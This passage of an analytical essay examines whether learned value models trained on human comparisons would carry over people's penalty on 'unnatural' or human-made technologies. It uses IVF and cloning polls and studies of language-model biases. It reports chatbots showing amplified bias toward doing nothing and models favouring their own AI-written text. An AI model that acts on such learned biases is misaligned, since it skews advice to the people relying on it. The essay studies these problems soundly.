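IVF could have become more acceptable because evidence of its safety improved, or because of habituation, in which repeated exposure weakens people's reaction to a technology without giving them a new reason to accept it. People who disliked IVF may also have died and been replaced by people who grew up with it.

The timing of the 1978 poll favours evidence over habituation as the explanation for the change in opinion. Gallup began interviewing ten days after Louise Brown's birth, which is too soon for most people to have got used to IVF and far too soon for generational change. Bailey thinks that a healthy baby changed people's minds. However, one healthy baby is weak evidence of safety. If IVF had caused serious defects in one birth in ten, the first baby would still have had a 90% chance of being healthy. Most women in the Harris survey seem to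 have understood this, since they wanted more tests. The birth may have mattered more because it led people to picture a family instead of a test tube. Or opinion may have shifted gradually between 1969 and 1978, before Brown was born.

Later evidence was much stronger. By 2019, more than 8 million babies had been born through IVF, according to Nautilus. But these births provided evidence and made IVF familiar at the same time, so it is difficult to tell which reduced opposition. A person whose niece was conceived by IVF knows that it can produce a healthy child, and also no longer finds it strange.

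Generational change probably explains some of the rise. In 1978, 71% of Americans under 30 favoured IVF, compared with 47% of those aged 50 or over. Among people with an opinion, 69% of all adults and 77% of under-30s favoured it in 1978, and 89% of adults found it acceptable in 2024. If nobody had changed their mind and every later generation had matched the young adults of 1978, support would have risen to about 77%, which accounts for 8 of the 20 points. This is a rough estimate because the questions were different in the two years. Later generations may have been more favourable than the young adults of 1978, but if that is because they grew up among healthy children conceived by IVF, evidence or habituation is also part of the explanation.

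Cloning is evidence against the idea that condemnation fades with time alone. Anyone under about 43 in 2026 was too young for Gallup's 2001 survey, so much of the adult population has changed since then, and films and news reports have made cloning familiar to nearly everyone. Yet acceptance of human cloning rose by only two points between that survey and the later one. People may need to see a technology used, not just hear about it, before they get used to it. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and record what they know about safety, whether they know anyone who has used the technology, and why they object to it.

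### What a fading objection proves

IVF is a good example for Sunstein, who thinks that rules against tampering misfire. He could say that people applied a crude rule to IVF, saw what it did for infertile couples, and dropped the rule in that case. But this assumes that the later judgment is right. The fact that 82% of Americans now accept IVF doesn't establish this, since a majority in 1969 held that it was against God's will.

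Those who defend the naturalness and playing-God heuristics as caution under ignorance don't have to regard early objections to IVF as mistaken. It was sensible to want more tests in 1978 and fewer once millions of children conceived through IVF had grown up healthy. This account also explains why most people still reject human cloning, which has no safety record. It explains less well why so many people approved of IVF after a single birth, or why people in 1969 cited God's will rather than birth defects.

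If naturalness has moral worth, people who have grown used to these technologies may have stopped noticing something that still matters. Kass accepts that people grow calm about things that once revolted them, and The Conversation raises the concern that the success of reproductive technology has made Americans complacent about unresolved ethical questions. Habituation can remove a good reaction as easily as a bad one. Medical students can stop feeling sick when they dissect bodies, which helps them work, but prison guards can also stop noticing distress that they need to notice. The fading of a reaction therefore doesn't show whether it was mistaken.

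Affection for the children can also lead people to stop condemning IVF, though it has little to do with whether the procedure is right. Parents who love a daughter conceived by IVF may hate to hear anyone call her conception wrong. But people can be glad that someone exists and still disapprove of how she came to exist, as they often do when a child is born from an affair.

The reason people gave up the objection matters more. Someone who opposed IVF because she expected it to harm the children, and then saw healthy ones, has learned that she was wrong about the facts. But if she objected because she thought conception should happen only through sex, the children's health isn't evidence against her view, and she may have just stopped thinking about it. Polls that record only approval and disapproval don't distinguish these two cases.

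Americans still disagree about discarding embryos, which is some evidence that they haven't just become numb to every objection to IVF. A defender of natural conception could reply that churches and anti-abortion groups have kept raising the embryo objection, while few people have campaigned for conception through sex.

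## Whether a learned value model would carry the heuristics to new cases

Most polls on IVF and cloning recorded what people thought but not why, and the comparisons that AI developers collect from human raters also leave out the reasons. Developers fit a learned value model to those comparisons and use it to score cases that no rater has judged. If the raters marked down human-made things, the model might also give a lower score to a technology invented years later.

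### How a penalty gets into the scores

Suppose raters compare pairs of remedies, one natural and one synthetic, that do equal harm, and pick the natural one 73% of the time, the same share as in the blood-clotting experiment. In the standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), that share corresponds to a score difference *d* of ln(0.73/0.27), so the synthetic remedy carries a penalty of about 1.0.

Training reaches this number through many small corrections. When a rater picks the natural remedy, training slightly raises its score and lowers the synthetic one's. When a rater picks the synthetic remedy, training does the reverse. Unexpected choices produce larger corrections. Once the gap reaches 1.0, each natural choice produces a correction proportional to 0.27, and each synthetic choice produces one proportional to 0.73. With 73 natural and 27 synthetic choices out of 100, the corrections cancel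 because 73 × 0.27 equals 27 × 0.73, so the gap stops growing.

How much the penalty affects the model's choices depends on how much harm lowers the score. Suppose comparisons between remedies with different amounts of harm show that each unit of harm lowers the score by 0.5. A synthetic remedy that does 10 units of harm then scores −5.0 − 1.0 = −6.0, the same as a natural remedy that does 12. The model will therefore favor a natural remedy over a synthetic one even if it does up to about two more units of harm. If each unit lowered the score by 2.0 instead, the same 73% preference would offset only half a unit of harm.

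Comparisons at a single level of harm don't show how the penalty for synthetic harm should grow with its size. A model could add a fixed penalty of two units or treat synthetic harm as 20% worse. Both give the same answer at 10 units, but to avoid 10,000 units of synthetic harm, the first would accept only two extra units of natural harm and the second would accept 2,000. If raters judged only small harms, developers can't use their ratings to choose between the two models.

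The model could also attach the penalty to the wrong feature. Descriptions of human-caused disasters often mention companies, negligence and lawsuits, so a model might learn to mark down anything that involves a company. Developers usually build a value model from a language model already trained on a huge amount of text, so the value model could pick up a link between "artificial" and "dangerous" from that text, even if no rater ever compared a natural cause with a human one.

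An average also hides differences among raters. If 73 people would always refuse the synthetic remedy and 27 would always choose it, the natural remedy is chosen 73% of the time, the same as if 100 people each leaned mildly towards it. The formula gives a penalty of 1.0 in both cases, which treats the 73 people's absolute opposition as a mild preference. Comparisons with unequal harm would reveal the difference, because the 73 would keep choosing the natural remedy however much harm it did. But a model with a single score for everyone still couldn't represent both groups.

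### Three explanations for the same choices

The penalty of 1.0 could come from at least three kinds of rater, and they correspond to the three views of the naturalness and playing-God heuristics:

- **Value:** The rater cares about harm and also about naturalness. For her, a synthetic remedy really is worse by 1.0, as people who think naturalness has moral worth would expect.
- **Error:** The rater cares only about harm, but a short-cut makes the synthetic remedy seem worse by 1.0. This is Sunstein's view of such judgments.
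- **Hidden risk:** The rater cares only about harm, but she suspects that synthetic remedies do two more units of it than anyone has told her. At 0.5 per unit, that also comes to 1.0. Defenders of caution under ignorance would recognise her reasoning.

In each case the natural remedy is ahead by 1.0, so the formula predicts raters will pick it 73% of the time. The explanations lead to different advice only when the situation changes. Suppose a laboratory develops a synthetic remedy that does 11 units of harm, and the natural one does 12. The table shows which remedy would best serve the raters under each explanation, and which one the fitted model would choose.

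| | New synthetic remedy | After decades of use with no hidden harm |
|---|---|---|
| Raters value naturalness | Natural | Natural |
| Raters make an error | Synthetic | Synthetic |
| Raters suspect hidden risk | Natural | Synthetic |
| Model as fitted | Natural | Natural |

The fitted model gives the same answers it would give if raters valued naturalness for its own sake, though nobody decided that they did. It assigns "synthetic" a single weight, which does not shrink as evidence of safety builds up. A more flexible model could learn to reduce the weight, but only from comparisons in which raters knew how long each remedy had been in use.

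### Why more choices don't settle it

Developers could test whether raters suspect hidden risks by telling them about a long safety record and checking whether their choices change. Distinguishing a value from an error is harder, because a rater with a settled value and a rater with a persistent mental shortcut might make the same choice in every case they are shown.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate what a person wants from her biases. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns what she wants into actions and contains all her biases. Any reward function is compatible with any pattern of behaviour, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour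 anyway.

If a woman always says that the platform's oil spill is worse than the natural seep's, at least four explanations could fit everything she will ever say. She might care about where the oil came from. She might care only about the dead birds but have a bias. She might want nothing and just answer this way. Or she might think the platform's spill is better and reliably say the opposite of what she believes.

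Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual scientific practice of preferring the simplest theory that fits would not rule out the absurd descriptions. They measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. "She wants to do whatever she does" adds almost nothing to a record of her behaviour, while a realistic account has to describe her values and her biases separately, so the absurd accounts are among the simplest. It also takes very little extra code to reverse a realistic account, so that she wants the opposite of everything and plans backwards.

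More data wouldn't help either, since the proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. A normative assumption would help, meaning a claim about what people want or how they go wrong that doesn't come only from watching them. Fried's test counts an intuition as a principle only if the person still holds it after examining it closely. It relies on the normative assumption that people's considered judgments are closer to their values than their quick ones.

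Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, so they must already share some normative assumptions. These assumptions make the problem less hopeless in everyday cases. For example, if a man walks into a glass door, nobody concludes that he wanted to. But people don't agree about whether it is irrational to dislike human-made things, so shared assumptions help least with the judgments at issue here.

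The standard formula assumes that people are noisily rational, which means that they usually choose what they think is better and make mistakes at random. Random mistakes push the choices towards an even split, but a mistake that most raters make in the same direction becomes part of the scores. Collecting more choices makes the estimate of the penalty more precise, but doesn't help developers decide whether they should want it. With 100 choices, a 73% result puts the penalty between about 0.55 and 1.44, and with 10,000 it is between 0.95 and 1.04.

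### Advice to do nothing

Chatbots provide some indirect evidence about what value models learn, because developers often use people's ratings of answers to tune chatbots. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports that chatbots showed a stronger omission bias than people did. Dolan (2025) describes the four experiments in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

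The first experiment gave 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems about cooperation to 285 Americans and four chatbots, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. In the dilemmas, the chatbots were more likely than people to favour doing nothing, even when acting would help more people. They also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Both tendencies appeared again in a second experiment with reworded dilemmas and in a third with everyday problems from Reddit. The people in the third experiment showed neither tendency.

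The last experiment compared three versions of one model, Llama 3.1. The version tuned for use as a chatbot had strong biases towards doing nothing and answering "no". The untuned version and a version tuned on data from psychology experiments did not. Maier concludes that the biases came from efforts to make the chatbot behave in ways the company and its users considered good.

If he is right, tuning on human ratings can produce a bias that people don't show when they face the same dilemmas themselves. One possible reason is that raters want a machine to be more cautious than they are. For example, a man who happily takes synthetic painkillers might give a higher rating to a chatbot that warns him about them. A value model trained on his ratings would be more averse to synthetic drugs than he is. However, the comparison involved only one family of models.

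Models also tend to object more than people do to harming some to help others. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models how much they agreed with various statements, for example that innocent people must sometimes die as collateral damage if this saves more people overall. On a seven-point scale, ordinary people averaged 3.31, GPT-4 averaged 2.04 and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 1.53. A few models were closer to people, and one small model was more accepting of such harm than people were.

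A model with these tendencies would probably be wary of releasing gene-edited mosquitoes, because the release is an action that might do harm. But omission bias is separate from the human-cause penalty, so we can't infer from this wariness how the model would compare a natural spill with a human-made one.

### Purity and more capable models

Other evidence suggests that a model might object to unnatural things less than people do. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) used moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Sanctity covers purity and degradation, so it is probably the closest of the six to the feeling that something is unnatural. Raimi and colleagues found that people who are averse to tampering with nature also tend to care about purity.

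Kirgis asked models from six companies to rate the wrongness of 116 short scenes from 0 to 4, then compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. On average, the models rated violations of sanctity, loyalty and authority less severely than people did, and violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average. They moved away from it mostly by giving less weight to loyalty and authority, so the result doesn't show that models give sanctity less and less weight as they improve.

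One of the sanctity scenes involves a man having sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it, and disapproval of this may have little in common with disapproval of cloning or modified maize. Kirgis also warns that his samples of questions and answers were small and that he can't tell which stage of training caused the differences.

Models sometimes become more like people as they improve. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on economic and financial decisions and found that larger or more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* tested 52 models on dilemmas for self-driving cars. The larger open models and the commercial ones were fairly close to people, but updating a model didn't reliably bring it closer. So a better model may or may not still share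 its raters' heuristics.

Sanctity seems to exist as a separate concept inside language models. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of 14 models as they processed moral scenes. For each moral foundation, they calculated a direction by subtracting the average activity for other scenes from the average for scenes about that foundation. They then tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled. The foundations were largely separable. This structure appeared during training on ordinary text, and later tuning changed parts of it. Pushing a model's activity along one of the directions shifted its moral answers in predictable ways.

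A value model that represents sanctity separately from harm could learn to penalise things as impure even when they do no extra harm. It could also apply that penalty to anything new that activates the sanctity direction, but Yu and colleagues didn't test whether human-made technologies activate it.

### When the label says "machine"

The closest comparisons to the two oil spills keep the outcome the same and vary whether a person or a machine caused it. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) described a fatal crash in a car controlled jointly by a human driver and an automated system, with the driver causing the crash in one version and the system in the other. Chinese participants in an earlier study had blamed the system and its manufacturer slightly more than the driver, averaging 7.92 against 7.42 on a ten-point scale. GPT-4's ratings were 9.01 for the system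 and 8.30 for the driver, while those of the older GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference.

The raw gap was 0.71 points for GPT-4 and 0.50 for people, so GPT-4's was about 1.4 times as large. The standardised difference makes the model look almost four times as biased (0.99 against 0.27) because it divides the gap by how much the answers vary, and GPT-4's answers varied much less. The question also named the manufacturer alongside the machine, and there are good reasons to hold a company to a higher standard than a tired driver.

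In a second experiment, GPT-4 rated the same action as more harmful when a machine was driving. This result is closer to the human-cause penalty because it concerns harm as well as blame. Chu and colleagues then wrote a new crash that was unlikely to be in the models' training data, and both models and people again judged the machine more harshly, so the models weren't just repeating answers to a familiar story. But a car is human-made whoever is driving it, and when a falling tree set off a crash in the second experiment, it did so in both versions. The experiment therefore compared human drivers with machines, not natural causes with human ones.

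Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, ran a larger test, using authorship labels. They took 30 passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau, who had retold one story about a bus passenger in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version in each of the 30 styles. 556 people and 13 models chose which passage better matched the style. Some saw no author labels, others saw the correct labels, and others saw the labels swapped.

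Without labels, people chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time and the models chose it 49.4%. With correct labels, the figures fell to 47.8% for people and 29.8% for the models. When the labels were swapped, so that GPT-4's text appeared to be human-written, they rose to 61.5% and 64.1%. The difference between correct and swapped labels was 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for the models.

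The formula for pairwise choices can turn these swings into penalties. Swapping the labels moves the AI label from one passage to the other, so the swing counts the penalty twice. Halving it gives a penalty of about 0.28 among people and 0.72 among models. If two passages were equally good, people would pick the one with the human label 57% of the time, and the models 67% of the time.

One of Queneau's exercises avoids the letter "e", but GPT-4's attempt contained nine of them. The models chose this failed version in 11 of 38 trials when it was correctly labeled, and in 23 of 36 when the label said a human had written it. People chose it less often under the human label (6 of 33) than under the correct one (12 of 31). These numbers are small, but they suggest that a label can change a model's judgment even when anyone could check the answer by counting letters.

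Haverals and Martin suggest that tuning on human preferences teaches models to defer to people, and that criticism of AI in the training text adds to the effect. They didn't test either explanation, but they ruled out Queneau's fame as the whole cause, because the models showed a similar bias when the labels were just "AI-authored" and "Human-authored".

But models can also favour AI-written text. In *AI AI Bias* (2024), Laurito, Davis and colleagues asked models to choose between products, one with an advertisement written by a human and the other with one written by a model, without saying who wrote which. GPT-4 chose the product with its own advertisement 88% of the time, while human research assistants preferred that advertisement 28% of the time. For scientific papers, GPT-4 chose the one with its own abstract 77% of the time, and the assistants chose it 60%. The human comparison is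 rough because there were few assistants and they could also answer that they had no preference.

The two results are compatible, because a model may mark down text labelled as AI-written but favour the style of AI writing when there is no label. Similarly, a model with a naturalness penalty might mark down "synthetic vanillin" but not "vanillin", even if both come from the same factory. Companies could then avoid the penalty by changing the description.

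### An experiment that could decide

None of these experiments keeps a harm the same while changing its cause from nature to humans. They also record language models' answers rather than a value model's scores. Researchers could fill both gaps by writing pairs of cases that differ only in whether nature or humans caused the harm, then giving them to human raters, a value model and a chatbot tuned with that model.

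A value model usually scores a reply to a question, so researchers can't just show it two disasters. They could ask which of two threats a charity should prevent first, then compare the scores of a reply that picks the natural threat and one that picks the human-made threat. The experiment would need several steps:

1. Match the threats on every harm a reader might imagine, such as deaths, injuries and damage to wildlife, with exact figures.
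2. Raise the number of deaths from the natural threat until the two replies get the same score. If 10 human-caused deaths match 12 natural ones, the penalty is two deaths. Repeating this with 1,000 deaths would show whether the penalty is fixed or proportional.
3. Vary blame and preventability separately from the cause, as in a fair test of people's own judgments.
4. Repeat the test with technologies invented for the experiment, so that the model can't rely on familiar opinions about cloning or nuclear power.
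5. Give the human raters a long safety record for some of the technologies, and ask them afterwards whether they stand by their choices.

The last step helps to distinguish the three explanations. If a penalty disappears when raters see a safety record, it was probably a suspicion of hidden risk. A penalty that remains looks like an error if raters reject it on reflection, or a value if they still defend it. This test explicitly relies on the normative assumption that reflection brings people closer to their values.

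To find out where a penalty on new technologies comes from, researchers could train two value models on the same comparisons, but balance one set so that natural and human-made options won equally often against each other. If only the model trained on the unbalanced set penalised new technologies, the penalty came from the raters. If both did, it probably came from the text used to train the original language model.

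Researchers would need to word the test questions very carefully. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral answers. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, added claims that experts or most people favoured one answer. On factual questions, nine models followed these claims more often when the claims supported the right answer. On moral questions, the models followed them about 37% of the time, whether or not the claims supported the benchmark's answer. A passing remark that many people find a technology unnatural could therefore create the penalty that researchers were trying to measure.

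### A proposal to deploy a new AI system

Suppose a hospital is considering an AI system that would decide, without a doctor, which emergency patients to treat first. At present, 12 in every 10,000 patients die because staff notice their illness too late. Trials suggest that 11 would die with the system, some because of its mistakes. If each death counts as one unit of harm and the value model treats the system like a synthetic remedy, the model adds two units to the 11, for a total of 13, and ranks the system below the present arrangement. The system would have to cut deaths below 10 to rank higher.

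If the raters' penalty was an error and the trials counted all the harm, the hospital should use the system, because one fewer patient in every 10,000 would die.

If the raters suspected hidden risk, two units is only a guess carried over from remedies. The hidden risk may be much smaller in a single hospital where doctors can overrule the system and switch it off. If every hospital in the country installed the same system, one fault could affect all of them at once, and two units might be far too few. Humanity's long survival limits how high the risk from natural hazards could be, but not the risk from a new system. The hospital would do better to estimate this system's hidden risk than to use an average from other technologies.

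If the raters valued naturalness, it matters what they meant by it. Someone who wants to leave wild nature alone has no reason to object to AI in a hospital waiting room, since no wild nature is affected. Someone who thinks only humans should make life-and-death decisions has a strong reason to object, and many people's moral objections to AI don't mention nature. A value model trained on judgments of remedies can't distinguish these two views, so it might apply the first person's objection to a case she doesn't care about and give the second person's objection far too little weight.

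The way the proposal is written could also affect its score, for reasons unrelated to the patients. If the hospital used a chatbot to write it, the results on advertisements suggest that the style might raise the score, while the results on authorship suggest that disclosing the chatbot's use might lower it.

### Keeping, correcting or staying uncertain

Developers who find such a penalty in a value model could keep it. The best reason is that it came from the raters, and a company that removes it replaces their judgment with its own. A rough penalty may also help when a model can't assess the evidence about a new technology, just as Gigerenzer's simple rules can beat careful calculation. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make a related claim in the title of their article, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

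But keeping the penalty also keeps any error in it and spreads that error more widely. Different doctors make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, whereas a model that advises a thousand hospitals makes the same mistake in all of them. The argument from respect for the raters also fails if training has amplified the penalty, because people who would accept two extra deaths to avoid a human-made risk haven't agreed to accept five. Developers should at least check that the model's penalty is no larger than the raters'.

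They could instead remove the penalty by adding 1.0 to the score of every human-made option or by balancing the training comparisons. They might also try to reduce it by changing the model's internal activity, as Yu and colleagues did with moral foundations. Correcting the penalty makes most sense where it comes from a factual error, such as raters overestimating the cancer risk from pesticides. It also makes sense where a hospital or regulator has already allowed separately for unknown risks, because those risks would otherwise be counted twice.

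Removing the penalty assumes it was an error, which the raters' choices can't establish. If raters were worried about hidden risk, removing it would make the model too willing to approve technologies that nobody understands yet. Adjusting the model's internal activity could also change more than developers intend, since a model that gives less weight to sanctity might also judge mistreatment of the dead less harshly.

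The remaining option is for the model to give some weight to each explanation. Suppose developers give 40% to value, 40% to error and 20% to hidden risk. In the hospital case, value and hidden risk each imply a penalty of two deaths and error implies none, so the average penalty is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 deaths. The system would prevent only one death, so the model advises against it. If a longer trial rules out any hidden risk, that explanation no longer implies a penalty, the average falls to 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 deaths, and the model's advice changes. Unlike a fixed penalty, this approach gives the hospital a reason to run the trial.

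The difficulty is choosing the weights. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, compares the problem to choosing between two physical theories that make exactly the same predictions. No experiment could favour either theory, but an engineer can use either. The choice between two accounts of what people want matters a great deal, because they can predict the same behaviour and still imply different treatment for the patients. More choices of the same kind will never change the weights, so the developers' first guess would stay in the model indefinitely.

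Averaging also handles absolute opposition poorly. A person who thinks no machine should ever decide who gets treated first would be right to say that counting her view as a 40% share of a two-death penalty ignores her objection. A hospital might need to put such a question to its patients or a legislature instead of including it in a score.

Even so, staying uncertain seems better than either keeping or removing the penalty everywhere, if developers look for evidence besides choices. They would learn more about the weights by asking a few hundred raters to explain their answers than by collecting another million comparisons. Explanations can be rationalisations, as Waytz and Young concede about the phrase "playing God", so developers would also have to check whether raters change their choices when the reasons they gave no longer apply.
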